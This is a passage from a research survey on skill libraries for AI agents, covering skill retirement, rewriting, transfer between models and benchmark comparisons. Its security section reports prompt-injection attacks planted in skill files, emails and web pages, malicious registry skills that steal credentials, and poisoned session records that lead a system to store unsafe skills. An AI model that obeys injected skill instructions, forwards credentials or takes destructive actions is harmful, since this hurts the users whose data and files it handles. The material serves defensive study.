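A skill with a score of 0.5 falls to 0.3 after one batch in which every task fails, and to 0.18 after two. The system retires a skill if its score falls below a threshold, or if a language model has voted against it more often than for it. This average also ignores task difficulty, which is the main weakness of Ratchet's score.

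SELM puts retired skills in a "graveyard", and no new skill may use their names. On SpreadsheetBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.5 per cent with the full system, 50.4 per cent without the graveyard and 42.5 per cent when the system accepted updates without testing them. In a run with a smaller model, adding five skills left accuracy unchanged at 17.5 per cent. Accuracy rose to 30.0 per cent in the next round, when the system added two skills and marked down four.

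*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that rejects any candidate too similar to a skill it removed as harmful, because blocking only the name would not stop the model from writing the same bad advice under a new one. If the system removed a skill because the model no longer needed it, the skill can return if the model starts failing without it. The system also protects new skills from removal until there is enough evidence about them. A strict size limit can undo this protection, because the system must remove the lowest-ranked skill even if it has barely tried it.

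*EvoMoSkill* (2026) avoids the problem of task difficulty by retesting each skill on the same tasks as when it entered the library. If the skill's success rate stays more than a set tolerance below the original, the system retires the skill and keeps its text as a draft for later revision. This detects skills that have stopped working, but not skills the model no longer needs. For those, *Beyond Gain* (2026) considers a rule that retires a skill once the model succeeds often enough without it.

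### Rewriting without feedback

Rewriting a skill without testing the result tends to remove the details that a model could not supply itself. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* reports how much performance six models lost after rewriting expert-written skills this way for 30 rounds. In each round, the model saw only the current text and a one-sentence description of the topic. Each model then used its own rewritten skills on SkillsBench tasks.

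The average pass rate started at 40.2 per cent and fell by 7.1 points after one round, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after 30, to 25.7 per cent. Every model did 10 to 23 points worse. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 78.7 per cent, slightly below the 81.1 per cent the models reached with no skill.

To identify the removed details, the researchers had each model write ten versions of a skill from the same one-sentence description. They split the experts' skills into items, such as a step, a command or a paragraph, and another model checked which items appeared in the ten versions. After 30 rounds, 84.2 per cent of the items found in all ten versions had survived, compared with 23.1 per cent of those found in none.

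When revising the skill for the supplier's dates, a model would keep the advice to check for blank cells, because it would give that advice anyway. It would be more likely to drop the fact that this supplier writes the day first, which it could not have known on its own.

The researchers then put the lost items back into the rewritten skills. Restoring the items that no model-written version contained recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, while restoring the other lost items recovered 4.4. This is good evidence that the missing knowledge caused much of the decline.

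SkillDiff leaves the expert's skill text unchanged, marks the items that the model would not have written, and adds an instruction to follow them exactly. It raised the average SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points. The gains for the six models ranged from 1.1 to 12.6 points, or 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 11 more of the benchmark's 87 tasks. For most of the models, the gain could be due to chance.

The study does not cover revisions that follow a failed test, though these can lose details too. A safer approach is to edit only the part of the skill that caused the failure, as ContractSkill does, and keep the earlier version.

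### Moving skills to another model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, tested how much the same expert-written skills help seven models by running each on 607 tasks with and without them. On 103 of these tasks, the skills raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B's by 8.8.

The researchers selected the 103 tasks because the skills helped the stronger models more than the weaker ones on them, so the size of the gap is partly a result of the selection. Over all 607 tasks, the skills helped every model a little, with no clear difference between strong and weak models.

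In 86 per cent of the failed runs by weak models, the agent broke a requirement that the skill already stated. Some agents treated a file format such as xlsx as a tool they could call, or gave up after an error. Others mistook an example in the skill for the task, met only some of the requirements or never checked the result.

The researchers turned these observations into a guide for rewriting skills. It requires a skill to separate tools from documents, begin with the user's task, give each step a completion condition and end with an independent check. When a strong model, Kimi-K3, used the guide to rewrite the skills without seeing any runs, the average score of three weak models rose from 29.4 to 38.7 per cent. The average fell to 27.1 per cent when the weak models used the guide to rewrite the skills themselves.

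Weak models could use the guide when they had evidence from failed runs. After five rounds of attempting a task and revising its skill, all seven models tested scored 2.0 to 5.1 points higher with the guide than without it. Yang and colleagues ran each round only once, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Some failures remained however clear the skill was, as when an agent corrected a script as instructed but never reran it.

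A stronger model may need less detail in its skills. *EvolvingBrain* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) compared general and detailed skills on Minecraft tasks and simulated scientific experiments. Limiting the smaller Qwen3.8-27B to general skills lowered its success rate by 6.6 and 4.3 points, compared with letting it use whichever level suited the situation. Limiting Kimi-K3 to detailed skills lowered its success rate by 5.2 and 5.6 points.

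A library that serves several models may therefore need more than one version of a skill. The results on repeated rewriting suggest that each version should be written from the original text, not from the previous model's version, so that details such as the supplier's date format are not lost.

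## Permissions and security when the library can change

When an agent revises a skill, it replaces text that a person may have reviewed. An operator with a fixed toolset seldom has this problem.

### What an operator can approve

An operator can review a fixed toolset once, tool by tool. Jiang and colleagues list per-tool permissions as the main control for tools, and a trust level, isolated execution and a record of origin as the controls for skills. Badhe and colleagues add that developers can verify a tool in advance through its schema, but can only partly verify a skill.

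If the agent that cleans the supplier's file has only two tools, one for reading spreadsheets in a certain folder and one for writing them there, it cannot email the delivery data to anyone, whatever its skills contain. If the agent has a code interpreter, the operator has to set such limits in the sandbox instead, by restricting which files a program can reach and whether it can use the network. The review also goes out of date if a vendor changes a tool, as can happen with MCP servers.

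A skill adds no authority of its own, because it acts only through the agent's tools. Badhe and colleagues express this as a rule for when a skill *s* may run:

T_s ⊆ T_permitted

A skill can run only if every tool it declares is permitted in the current situation, so a skill that needs email cannot run in a session where email isn't permitted. But the rule doesn't restrict how a skill combines permitted tools. An operator might let an agent read the customer list for one job and send email for another, and a skill could then email the list to an outside address without further permission.

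### A harmless script that changes after approval

The version of fix_dates.py that the operator approved saves the cleaned spreadsheet under a new name and leaves the supplier's file alone. Suppose the agent later notices that the user renames the copy every week, because another program expects the original name. It revises the script to save the user that step:

```diff
-    book.save(path.replace(".xlsx", "_clean.xlsx"))
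+    book.save(path)
```

The new version runs in the same interpreter, on the same folder, with the same permission to write. It also passes its test, which only compares the converted dates with known answers. The script then misreads the dates in a file from an American supplier. The old version would have left the original file for the user to return to, but the new version has overwritten it.

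The operator could have prevented this by giving the agent read-only access to the folder of incoming files and write access to a different folder. The revised script would then have stopped with an error. Unlike the review of the first version, this restriction also applies to every later version.

Skills from other people can also change after a review. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, the firm says, reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). The skill relied on material at a web address, and the firm replaced that material after the checks (Hoppe, 2026, *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*). Criminals have cloned existing skills and only later added code that steals credentials (TechRadar, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*).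 One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

### Instructions in files that the agent trusts

An agent treats a skill file as a procedure to follow, so harmful instructions there may be more effective than similar instructions elsewhere. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can have access to files, email and passwords. The study used 120 cases in five professional settings, such as finance and healthcare. Each case placed harmful content in either a skill file, an email from a trusted sender or a web page. The agent encountered it in the middle of a conversation of up to 64 turns about ordinary work.

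The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the whole harmful action. They ran each case three times and used the majority result. These are the percentages of successful attacks in OpenClaw:

| Model | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
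| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 60.0 |

Skill files were the most dangerous channel for every model. Li cites an average attack success rate of 69.4 per cent for them, but that figure counts Sonnet three times because it includes tests in two other harnesses. The average for the five models in the table is 75.5 per cent. In Nanobot, one of the other harnesses, email attacks on Sonnet succeeded more often than skill attacks (62.5 against 50.0 per cent), so the ranking of channels depends partly on the harness.

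The risk also depends heavily on the model. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60 to 63 per cent of the cases designed to cause it. All five models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so current rates may differ. A fixed set of cases can also understate the danger from a persistent attacker. Li cites a study in which automated refinement of malicious skills raised their success rate from 10.9 to 95.1 per cent.

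Tools from outside suppliers carry a similar risk. *ClawGuard* (2026) found that models with strong safety training now resist most attacks through web pages, but attacks through skill files and MCP tools remain highly effective unless something checks the agent's actions while it runs. A fixed toolset is therefore safer mainly when the operator trusts whoever supplies the tools.

### What audits of public skills found

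Millions of public skills are now available, and attackers have used the registries that distribute them to spread malicious ones. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count of more than 800 planted skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, about a fifth of its contents. Pogorelec (2026) reports that more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS computers.

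Audits give very different estimates of how common malicious skills are. Li cites one that collected 98,380 skills and counted only those whose malicious behaviour the researchers had confirmed. *SkillTester* (2026) reports an audit by the security company Snyk, which looked for flaws and malicious content and confirmed the malicious content by hand. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers skills submitted to the company's malware-checking service. *SkillProbe* (2026) used cooperating agents to audit the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

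| Reported by | Sample | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 98,380 public skills | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| *SkillTester* | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| *SkillTester* | The same 3,984 skills | 534 with a critical security issue | 13.4% |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted skills | 6,637 malicious | 18.5% |
| *SkillProbe* | 2,500 most downloaded on ClawHub | 759 broke security rules | 30.4% |

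The last two figures are poor estimates of how many public skills are malicious. People may submit a skill to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, and a skill can break a security rule without being malicious. SkillProbe's result is still useful to someone choosing a skill, because popular skills broke rules about as often as less popular ones.

Some unsafe skills result from carelessness. Li describes a sample of 17,022 skills, of which 520 exposed passwords or other secrets. Most of the faults came from debugging messages. For example, a script that prints its connection settings sends the password into the model's context with the rest of its output.

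Registries already scan for malicious skills, but their scanners miss many. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and two researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were in three registries that have or claim security checks. ClawHub, for instance, uses VirusTotal and its own moderation software. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares the registry's verdicts with the results of three scanners, which often disagree.

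Malicious skills are also hard to find because they are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 90 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. Among 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious, it would catch 141 and raise about 980 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be right. In a study that Li cites, scanners flagged 2,887 skills, but only 0.52 per cent still looked suspicious after the researchers considered the code repositories they came from.

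### When manipulated experience becomes a skill

An attacker may not need to publish a skill, because the session records that a self-evolving system learns from can contain text from outsiders, such as a supplier's spreadsheet. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether manipulated records could make SkillClaw, a system that learns shared skills from the sessions of many users, write an unsafe skill.

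Each trial gave SkillClaw 30 records about spreadsheet tasks, three of them from the simulated attacker, who could read the current skill but not edit it. The updated skill contained the unsafe instruction in 546 of 600 trials. One of the four kinds of instruction was to delete the source files after producing the output, which would cause a loss similar to the overwriting of the supplier file. That instruction entered the skill in 139 of 150 trials. The researchers used harmless stand-ins and never ran the instructions, so the result concerns only what the system stored.

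Rates varied by model, from 70 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 100 per cent for two others. Chen and colleagues had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks, which might have stopped some of the updates but do not examine where a record came from. In a second system, Trace2Skill, the unsafe instruction entered the skill in 369 of 600 trials.

Repetition made the attack much more effective. In one set of 25 trials, a single manipulated record succeeded 5 times, two records 21 times and three records every time. Ratchet's rule that a skill needs at least three similar failures protects against accidents, but it would not by itself stop someone who can contribute three records. Testing whether a skill is useful may not catch the attack either, since an agent with a poisoned skill solved 20 of 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 without any skill.

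An honest mistake can persist in the same way. If the agent stores the wrong order of day and month, it may follow that order in every later session and produce new records that seem to confirm it. Chen and colleagues warn of this feedback loop but did not measure it.

### Safeguards and their costs

A record of where a skill came from helps an operator trace a bad rule, but the author's name is not enough, because in SkillClaw the operator's own system wrote the unsafe skills. Chen and colleagues recommend also recording which sessions and users supported each rule, which model wrote it and exactly what changed. They also tested a filter that accepts a pattern only if it comes from at least three independent users and no single group dominates. The filter blocked all 25 manipulated updates and accepted the one legitimate update they tried.

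This filter is still a proposal, and a small office may not have three independent users. Another drawback is that the records may contain customers' data that the firm would otherwise delete. Li found that registries show how popular a skill is but not the history of its edits.

Version history is easier to introduce because a team can keep a skill folder's files in ordinary version control. Some research systems, such as Ratchet, already restore earlier libraries automatically. Others test an edit in a separate copy before it replaces the version in use, which delays improvements but keeps untested edits away from users. Rolling back a skill does not undo actions the agent took with it, such as overwriting a spreadsheet or sending an email, and it may break another skill that the agent has since adapted to the new version.

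Permissions for each skill are less developed. The Agent Skills format has an experimental field for pre-approved tools, which reduces approval requests but doesn't limit what the skill can do. Li proposes that every package also declare its dependencies, its permissions and the network addresses it uses. Skill authors would have to keep these lists accurate, because a missing entry could stop a legitimate task.

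ClawGuard goes further by checking the agent's actions at run time. It reduced the success rate of skill and MCP attacks on every model tested, almost to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it is a research prototype. VirusTotal's checks are available now inside the OpenClaw and Hermes agents. By default, the agent keeps working if the service is unreachable (VirusTotal, 2026). Users can turn on strict blocking, but it applies only to exact copies of files already known to be malicious.

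NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox that controls access to files and the network. In Wei and colleagues' ClawSafety tests, attacks on Sonnet succeeded in 45.8 per cent of cases in NemoClaw and 40.0 per cent in ordinary OpenClaw. The NemoClaw percentages are consistent with 24 cases per channel rather than 40, so the difference could be due to chance, but the tests give no evidence that the sandbox reduced the success rate.

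This is probably because many of the harmful actions took place in files the agent needed for its work, such as a draft email. A sandbox can keep a faulty date script away from the payroll, but not from the spreadsheet it has to edit. Tighter limits also remove useful abilities, such as emailing the supplier about an unclear date.

Human review can catch harmful changes that the permissions allow. However, Li expects some systems to make between 100 and 1,000 edits a day, and at five minutes per edit, even 100 would take a reviewer more than eight hours. An operator could limit review to edits that change what a skill writes, deletes or sends. Exempting all plain-text edits would be a mistake, because 62 per cent of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's sample contained no malicious code, only written instructions. VirusTotal also recommends that no skill should change an agent's memory or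 configuration files without the user's explicit approval, since such changes can outlast the skill.

### The advantage of readable skills

Stored skills are easier to inspect than changed weights, which people can check only by testing how the model behaves. Even among the 6,637 malicious skills in VirusTotal's sample, only 90 hid their instructions from a person viewing the file normally, and the company recommends checking the raw text to find those.

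People have less opportunity to review code that an agent writes for one use and then discards. Unless a person approves each command, they can read the code only in the transcript, after it has run. An agent without a library could also overwrite the supplier's file, and a reviewer would have no earlier script to compare with the new one. With a stored skill, the change between versions is a single line, which a reviewer can see before the next file arrives.

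People can also remove a bad skill without retraining anything. The largest audit confirmed 157 malicious skills, and 93.6 per cent of them disappeared from the registries after the researchers reported them. Removing a skill from a registry does not delete copies that users have already installed.

Some faults are hard to see even in readable files. In the study of exposed secrets, the researchers found 76.3 per cent of cases only by analysing a skill's instructions and code together. Li also cites evidence that many skill descriptions omit information users need, such as the skill's limits and outputs.

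## What controlled comparisons show

Testing, repairing and securing a skill library is worthwhile only if the agent does better with the library than without it. Many experiments that seem to measure this also change something else, such as the tools the agent can call or the number of attempts it gets.

### What a fair comparison needs

The gain from a library is a difference between two success rates on the same tasks:

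gain = P(M, H, A, B, L) − P(M, H, A, B, ∅)

Here *M* is the model, *H* the harness, *A* the set of tools and *B* the budget of steps or tokens. One agent has the library *L* and the other has an empty library. If anything besides *L* differs between the two terms, the measured gain includes its effect. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a similar design, in which only the available skills and the agent's memory vary for a given task, harness and model. It has four tasks and three runs per setting, so it is more useful as a template than as evidence.

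The budget should include the tokens spent building the library. An agent that has practised on 60 supplier files has used far more computation than one seeing its first file. The second agent could have spent the same tokens checking its answer.

A comparison should also use tasks that are new to the agent. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested a service sold by their company, Zep, which turns a strong model's verified runs into skills. With these skills, three weaker models' pass rates on the same tasks rose by 4.5 to 18.8 points, mostly on tasks that the strong model had solved. This is good evidence that a weaker model can repeat a stronger model's work. As Chalef and colleagues acknowledge, their main benchmarks do not test whether the skills help with new tasks.

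Any added text in the context can change an agent's behaviour, so a careful experiment includes a placebo. *SkillCenter* (2026) compared skills found by keyword search with three irrelevant skills of matched length. The retrieved skills never did better than the irrelevant ones. When the researchers supplied the right skill directly, it made a decisive difference only on tasks whose conventions the model could not have known.

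An agent can also use experience by rereading the records of its earlier tasks, without building a skill library. A comparison of skill libraries and fixed toolsets should therefore include a third agent that receives the same experience but no skills. Each setting also needs several runs, because identical agents can get different scores by chance.

### Expert-written skills in SkillsBench

SkillsBench is the largest comparison of agents with and without expert-written skills. For the current version, Li and colleagues ran 18 pairs of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with the skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. A test script marked each result. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, a gain of 16.6 points. The gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. In the first version of the benchmark, from February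 2026, the average gain was 16.2 points with older models.

Three models ran in two harnesses each, and all three gained more in the one made by the model's own developer:

| Model | Gain in OpenHands | Gain in the developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 19.7 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.1 | 18.2 (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 24.8 (Gemini CLI) |

The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average and account for 7.7 points of the 16.6-point average gain. In one of them, the agent has to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents improvised statistics and passed in 1.9 per cent of runs. The skill named the US Geological Survey's standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls for it. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5 per cent.

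Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four of the 54 runs per condition, so some of these drops may be due to chance. Li and colleagues compared individual runs and found that the skill sometimes led the agent into an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would otherwise have used, or relied on software the agent could not debug.

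The 16.6 points are an estimate of what good skills can do on tasks that need them. Reviewers accepted only 87 of 400 proposed tasks and rejected any that an agent could solve without procedural guidance. The skills scored 10.1 out of 12 for quality on average, compared with 6.2 for public skills. In the study by Liu and colleagues, much of the benefit disappeared when agents had to find the right skill among thousands.

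The most effective skills also included details that the test script checks, such as the exact file format. These details are useful in an office too, where a colleague's program may reject the wrong format, but gains from them are not evidence that the agent reasons better. SkillsBench has no placebo either, although Li and colleagues list one as future work.

### Skills written before the first attempt

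Li and colleagues also tested whether agents could write the skills themselves. In a first session, an agent received the task, its files and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with an instruction not to solve the task. In a second session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only the new skills. The figures are pass rates in per cent:

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
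|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. In the first version of the benchmark, where the agent wrote its notes immediately before solving the task, the average drop was 1.3 points, close to no effect. Missing runs explain little of the larger drop. Three to eight of the 261 runs per pair are missing, which could lower a score by at most 1 to 3 points.

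To find out why the skills failed, the researchers read the records of 12 runs, which they had chosen because the scores differed sharply between conditions. They found four kinds of problem:

- The second agent often never opened the skills. In Codex and Gemini CLI, 10 of 12 records contain no mention of them.
- Writing the skills used up the time for the task. In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. On a task that required converting a 3D scene, the first agent produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder, as it had instructions not to solve the task. The trial ended before the second agent had produced anything.
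- Some skills contained confident mistakes. A skill for measuring a 3D scan stated that the coordinates were in millimetres and built in a conversion by a factor of 1,000. Both runs that used it reported a mass a thousand times off, although every other step was correct. The expert-written skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well.)
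- The clearest success was a leaked answer. The first agent worked in the same environment that the test would check. Its skill for repairing an unstable web page listed the faulty components and every element that the test inspects. Claude Code always passed with this skill and never with the expert-written one, but the skill would be useless for any other page.

The audit doesn't fully explain the result. A skill that the agent never opens should barely change its pass rate, yet the rate was 11 points lower. The shared trial is a plausible cause in Claude Code, but not in Codex and Gemini CLI, where the agents wrote the skills in advance. Twelve selected runs are also too few to show how common each problem was.

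The agents in this test wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no failures or test results to learn from, only what the model already knew or could guess from the files. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking an agent to write a skill before it starts work, but it does not measure learning from experience.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu et al., 2026) tests both kinds of self-written skill with one model, GPT-6 Luna in Codex, on 83 SkillsBench tasks. In its system, an agent tries a skill on practice tasks, studies the failures and revises the skill up to four times. An independent reviewer rejects revisions that make no real difference or that the agent never opens. As in normal use, the agent solving the task decides whether to open the skill.

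| Skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Self-written before any attempt | 42.9% |
| Expert-written | 56.4% |
| Revised from results, with a fixed revision guide | 55.9% |
| Revised from results, with a guide the system had improved | 60.7% |

Skills revised based on results raised the pass rate by 10 to 15 points, while skills written in advance lowered it by 2.6 points. The 4.3-point lead over the experts is less certain because it amounts to fewer than four of the 83 tasks. The system also depends on a test that scores every practice attempt, and many office tasks have no such test.

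### How many skills, and how long

Li and colleagues also grouped the SkillsBench tasks by the number of expert-written skills attached to them and by the total length of those skills:

| Group | Gain in points | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 18.0 | 32.2% | 50.2% | 23 |
| Two or three skills | 19.0 | 34.4% | 53.4% | 43 |
| Four or more skills | 10.1 | 34.8% | 44.9% | 21 |
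| Compact text | 19.0 | 37.6% | 56.6% | 22 |
| Standard length | 21.5 | 19.8% | 41.2% | 22 |
| Detailed text | 14.5 | 39.3% | 53.8% | 38 |
| Comprehensive text | 0.7 | 39.3% | 40.0% | 5 |

Short, focused skills did best, and the longest ones barely helped. The researchers recommend writing down the details an agent could not infer instead of aiming for completeness. For the supplier's dates, one line giving the order of day and month would help more than a page on date formats in general.

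This comparison is weaker than the one between skills and no skills, because no task was tested with both a short skill and a long one. Tasks with four skills may combine more kinds of work. The three groups sorted by number of skills started from similar pass rates, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation, but the group with the longest text has only five tasks. The figures also count only the skills made for each task, so they do not measure the effect of adding skills for other tasks to the library. In EvoHarnessBench's small libraries, adding such skills left the pass rate unchanged.

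### Learning over a hundred tasks

*ContinualSkillBench*, from August 2026, measures learning from experience. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The tasks in each field run from easy to hard and share underlying skills, so earlier work can help with later work. The finance tasks, for example, progress from simple calculations to market analysis and then to strategic decisions.

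After each task, the agent receives feedback from the evaluator and can create or change skills for later tasks. Compared with attempting every task from scratch, this raised the average score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agent in this comparison kept its earlier conversation as well as its skills, so either could have produced the gain. The researchers therefore added a third condition in which the agent did the same tasks in the same order, with the same context and feedback, but could not write skills. They ran it with two models in law, finance and healthcare. The average scores were:

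| Model | Each task from scratch | Past context and feedback | Past context, feedback and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.466 | 0.584 | 0.579 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.464 | 0.555 | 0.556 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the context and feedback. Part of what the agents learned was probably the expected answer format. On the 28 healthcare tasks that require an exact match, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 9 correct answers to 24 when it could see past tasks and feedback, and it also scored 24 with skills.

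On exact-match tasks, which have one correct answer, explicit skills did better than context alone in five of the six combinations of model and field and equally well in the sixth, but each of the five differences was between one and three tasks. On tasks where a program checks a file or the state of an application, skills were better in three combinations, equal in two and worse in one. On open-ended tasks, which a language model marks against a list of criteria, context alone did better in five of six combinations. The researchers suggest that skills help an agent follow a rigid procedure but may tie it too closely to earlier solutions when the task is open.

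GPT-4o, the oldest model in the benchmark, stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because it tended to write a narrow skill for each task instead of combining similar ones.

Because the agent with skills also kept its past context, the experiment shows how little a library adds to a long memory, but not how well it would replace one. An office agent usually starts a session without last week's conversation, and carrying along a year of conversations would be expensive. A thousand-token skill that performs as well as a long transcript would therefore be a good result, but testing for it would require a fourth condition, with skills and no past context.

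### Distilled skills and raw records

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. Its 180 tasks cover six kinds of work, including debugging code, processing data and scheduling. Each kind has five families of six tasks, and the tasks in a family share a procedure, such as collecting all the results from a web service that delivers them one page at a time.

The agent learns from the first three tasks of each family. After an attempt, a separate model call receives a summary of what the agent did and the test results, and may write or revise a skill. The library then stays fixed while the agent attempts three harder tasks. The first hides the need for the procedure inside a broader request, the second offers a shortcut that passes superficial checks, and the third requires several skills together.

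The researchers compared the skills with two controls. One agent had no memory at all, and another could look up condensed records of its own attempts at the same family. They call these records raw trajectories, although a program had already shortened them. Averaged over ten models, the agent without memory solved 34.7 per cent of the harder tasks. The table shows how other forms of memory changed that figure:

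| What the agent had on the harder tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Records of its own attempts | +2.9 |
| Expert-written skills, never revised | −2.4 |
| Expert-written skills, revised after failures | −0.7 |
| Expert-written skills, revised after every task | +0.8 |
| Self-written skills, from the task description only | −2.6 |
| Self-written skills, revised after failures | −2.6 |
| Self-written skills, revised after every task | +0.4 |

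Agents did best with records of earlier attempts, and Lei and colleagues conclude that agents lose useful details when they turn an attempt into a skill. But the differences are small, as a change of 2.9 points is fewer than three of the 90 harder tasks each model attempted. The stronger finding is that no way of writing skills brought a substantial gain on tasks the agent had not practised.

The researchers also let the agents repeat the practice tasks with the finished library. With self-written skills revised after failures, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 48.9 per cent of them, compared with 38.9 per cent without skills. On the harder tasks, its success rate fell from 37.8 per cent without skills to 32.2 per cent with them, a drop that testing only on the practice tasks would have missed.

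Expert-written skills hurt slightly here but added 16.6 points in SkillsBench, mainly because Lei and colleagues deliberately made theirs incomplete. Their skills covered the first task of a family and left gaps for the agent to fill from experience, which few agents did well. Forcing agents to add scripts or reference files at every revision made the libraries larger but not reliably better. Opus 4.6 improved slightly, to 40.0 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 35.6 to 27.8 per cent.

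*EconSkills* (2026) reports the opposite result about records and skills. Its agents had up to 30 steps to look up current economic data on real websites, and they attempted each of 100 new variants of earlier tasks three times. They succeeded in 41.0 per cent of runs without help, 49.3 per cent with the matching skill, and 7.0 per cent with the record of one matching earlier run.

The difference may arise because Lei and colleagues condensed their records, whereas the agents in *EconSkills* received an entire run, including many clicks that may no longer have fitted the page. If so, records of web sessions need condensing more than records of code or documents do. *EconSkills* also supplied the right skill directly, so the 8.3-point gain does not account for any loss from having to search for it.

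In *EconSkills*, the skill turned 46 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures, a net gain of 25 successes. If the skill had no effect, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time, according to a standard test for paired results. The 300 pairs come from only 100 task variants, so the uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

### The tools inside the skills

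If a skill package contains programs and the control agent has none, the two agents differ in their tools *A* as well as their library *L*. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, measured the effects of tools and library separately in investment management. Their tasks include choosing a portfolio under constraints, estimating its losses in a crisis (stress testing) and naming its main risks. Scoring programs grade the answers from 0 to 1, and every agent has at most 12 turns.

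Averaged over eight models, agents scored 0.366 without skills, 0.528 with expert-written packages and 0.371 with skills they had written themselves in the same session. The expert packages added 0.162, while the self-written skills added only 0.005, and their true effect could be zero. The expert packages helped most in optimisation, where they contained tested solvers. On the simplest portfolio task, the score rose from 0.247 to 0.719 with them.

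An earlier version of the study, *FinSkillBench* (2026), gave the same headline figures and concluded that reliable skills can matter as much as the choice of model. For the new version, Bek and colleagues also tested agents that had only the documents or only the tools:

| Tasks | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Full package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve kinds | 0.366 | 0.422 | 0.561 | 0.528 |
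| Constrained portfolio | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.629 | 0.505 |
| Stress testing | 0.017 | 0.086 | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| Naming risks | 0.023 | 0.382 | 0.029 | 0.332 |

The documents alone added 0.056 and the tools alone added 0.195. Together they added about 0.16, which is 0.089 less than the sum of the two. Agents with only the tools, in effect a fixed toolset, did better on average than agents with the whole skill package. One reason is the 12-turn limit, since agents that spend turns finding and reading documents have fewer left for calculation.

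The tools-only agents' lead is uncertain. They could call the tools directly, while the agents with packages had to run them through a separate script command. A scheduling fault also caused false time-outs in 61 per cent of GPT-5.4's script runs in the full-package condition. Correcting for this fault and three scoring flaws raised GPT-5.4's score with the package from 0.520 to 0.680. The main finding, that most of the benefit came from tools, is better supported, because the gap between 0.056 and 0.195 is much wider than the tools-only agents' lead.

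Documents made the difference when the agent had to name risks, mostly by telling it which words to use. The scoring program accepted only four exact labels, which the expert-written document lists. When the researchers relaxed the scoring of wording, the gain from the full package on this task fell from 0.376 to 0.079 for the six models that worked properly. Similarly, an agent that does not know which labels a firm's house style uses will get them wrong, and a short list is enough to correct it.

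Agents with self-written skills used a median of 40,034 tokens per task, twice as many as agents without skills. In a smaller follow-up that no longer cut off long documents, self-written skills improved the score by 0.039, and human-written documents improved it by 0.066 more than that. Neither experiment let agents keep, test and correct their skills over many tasks.

Good scores on separate tasks also did not guarantee a good result when GPT-4.1 carried out nine in a row. All 33 portfolios complied with the client's rules when every stage started from correct input, but none did when the agent worked from its own earlier results. At the first stage, the agent recorded the client's limits in a form that the next program did not recognise, so most of them were lost. Later checks compared the portfolio with only the remaining rules and reported no problem. This was one model with one client's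 rules, but the same could happen if an agent misread a supplier's dates and then checked its work against its own reading.

### An advantage from an empty library

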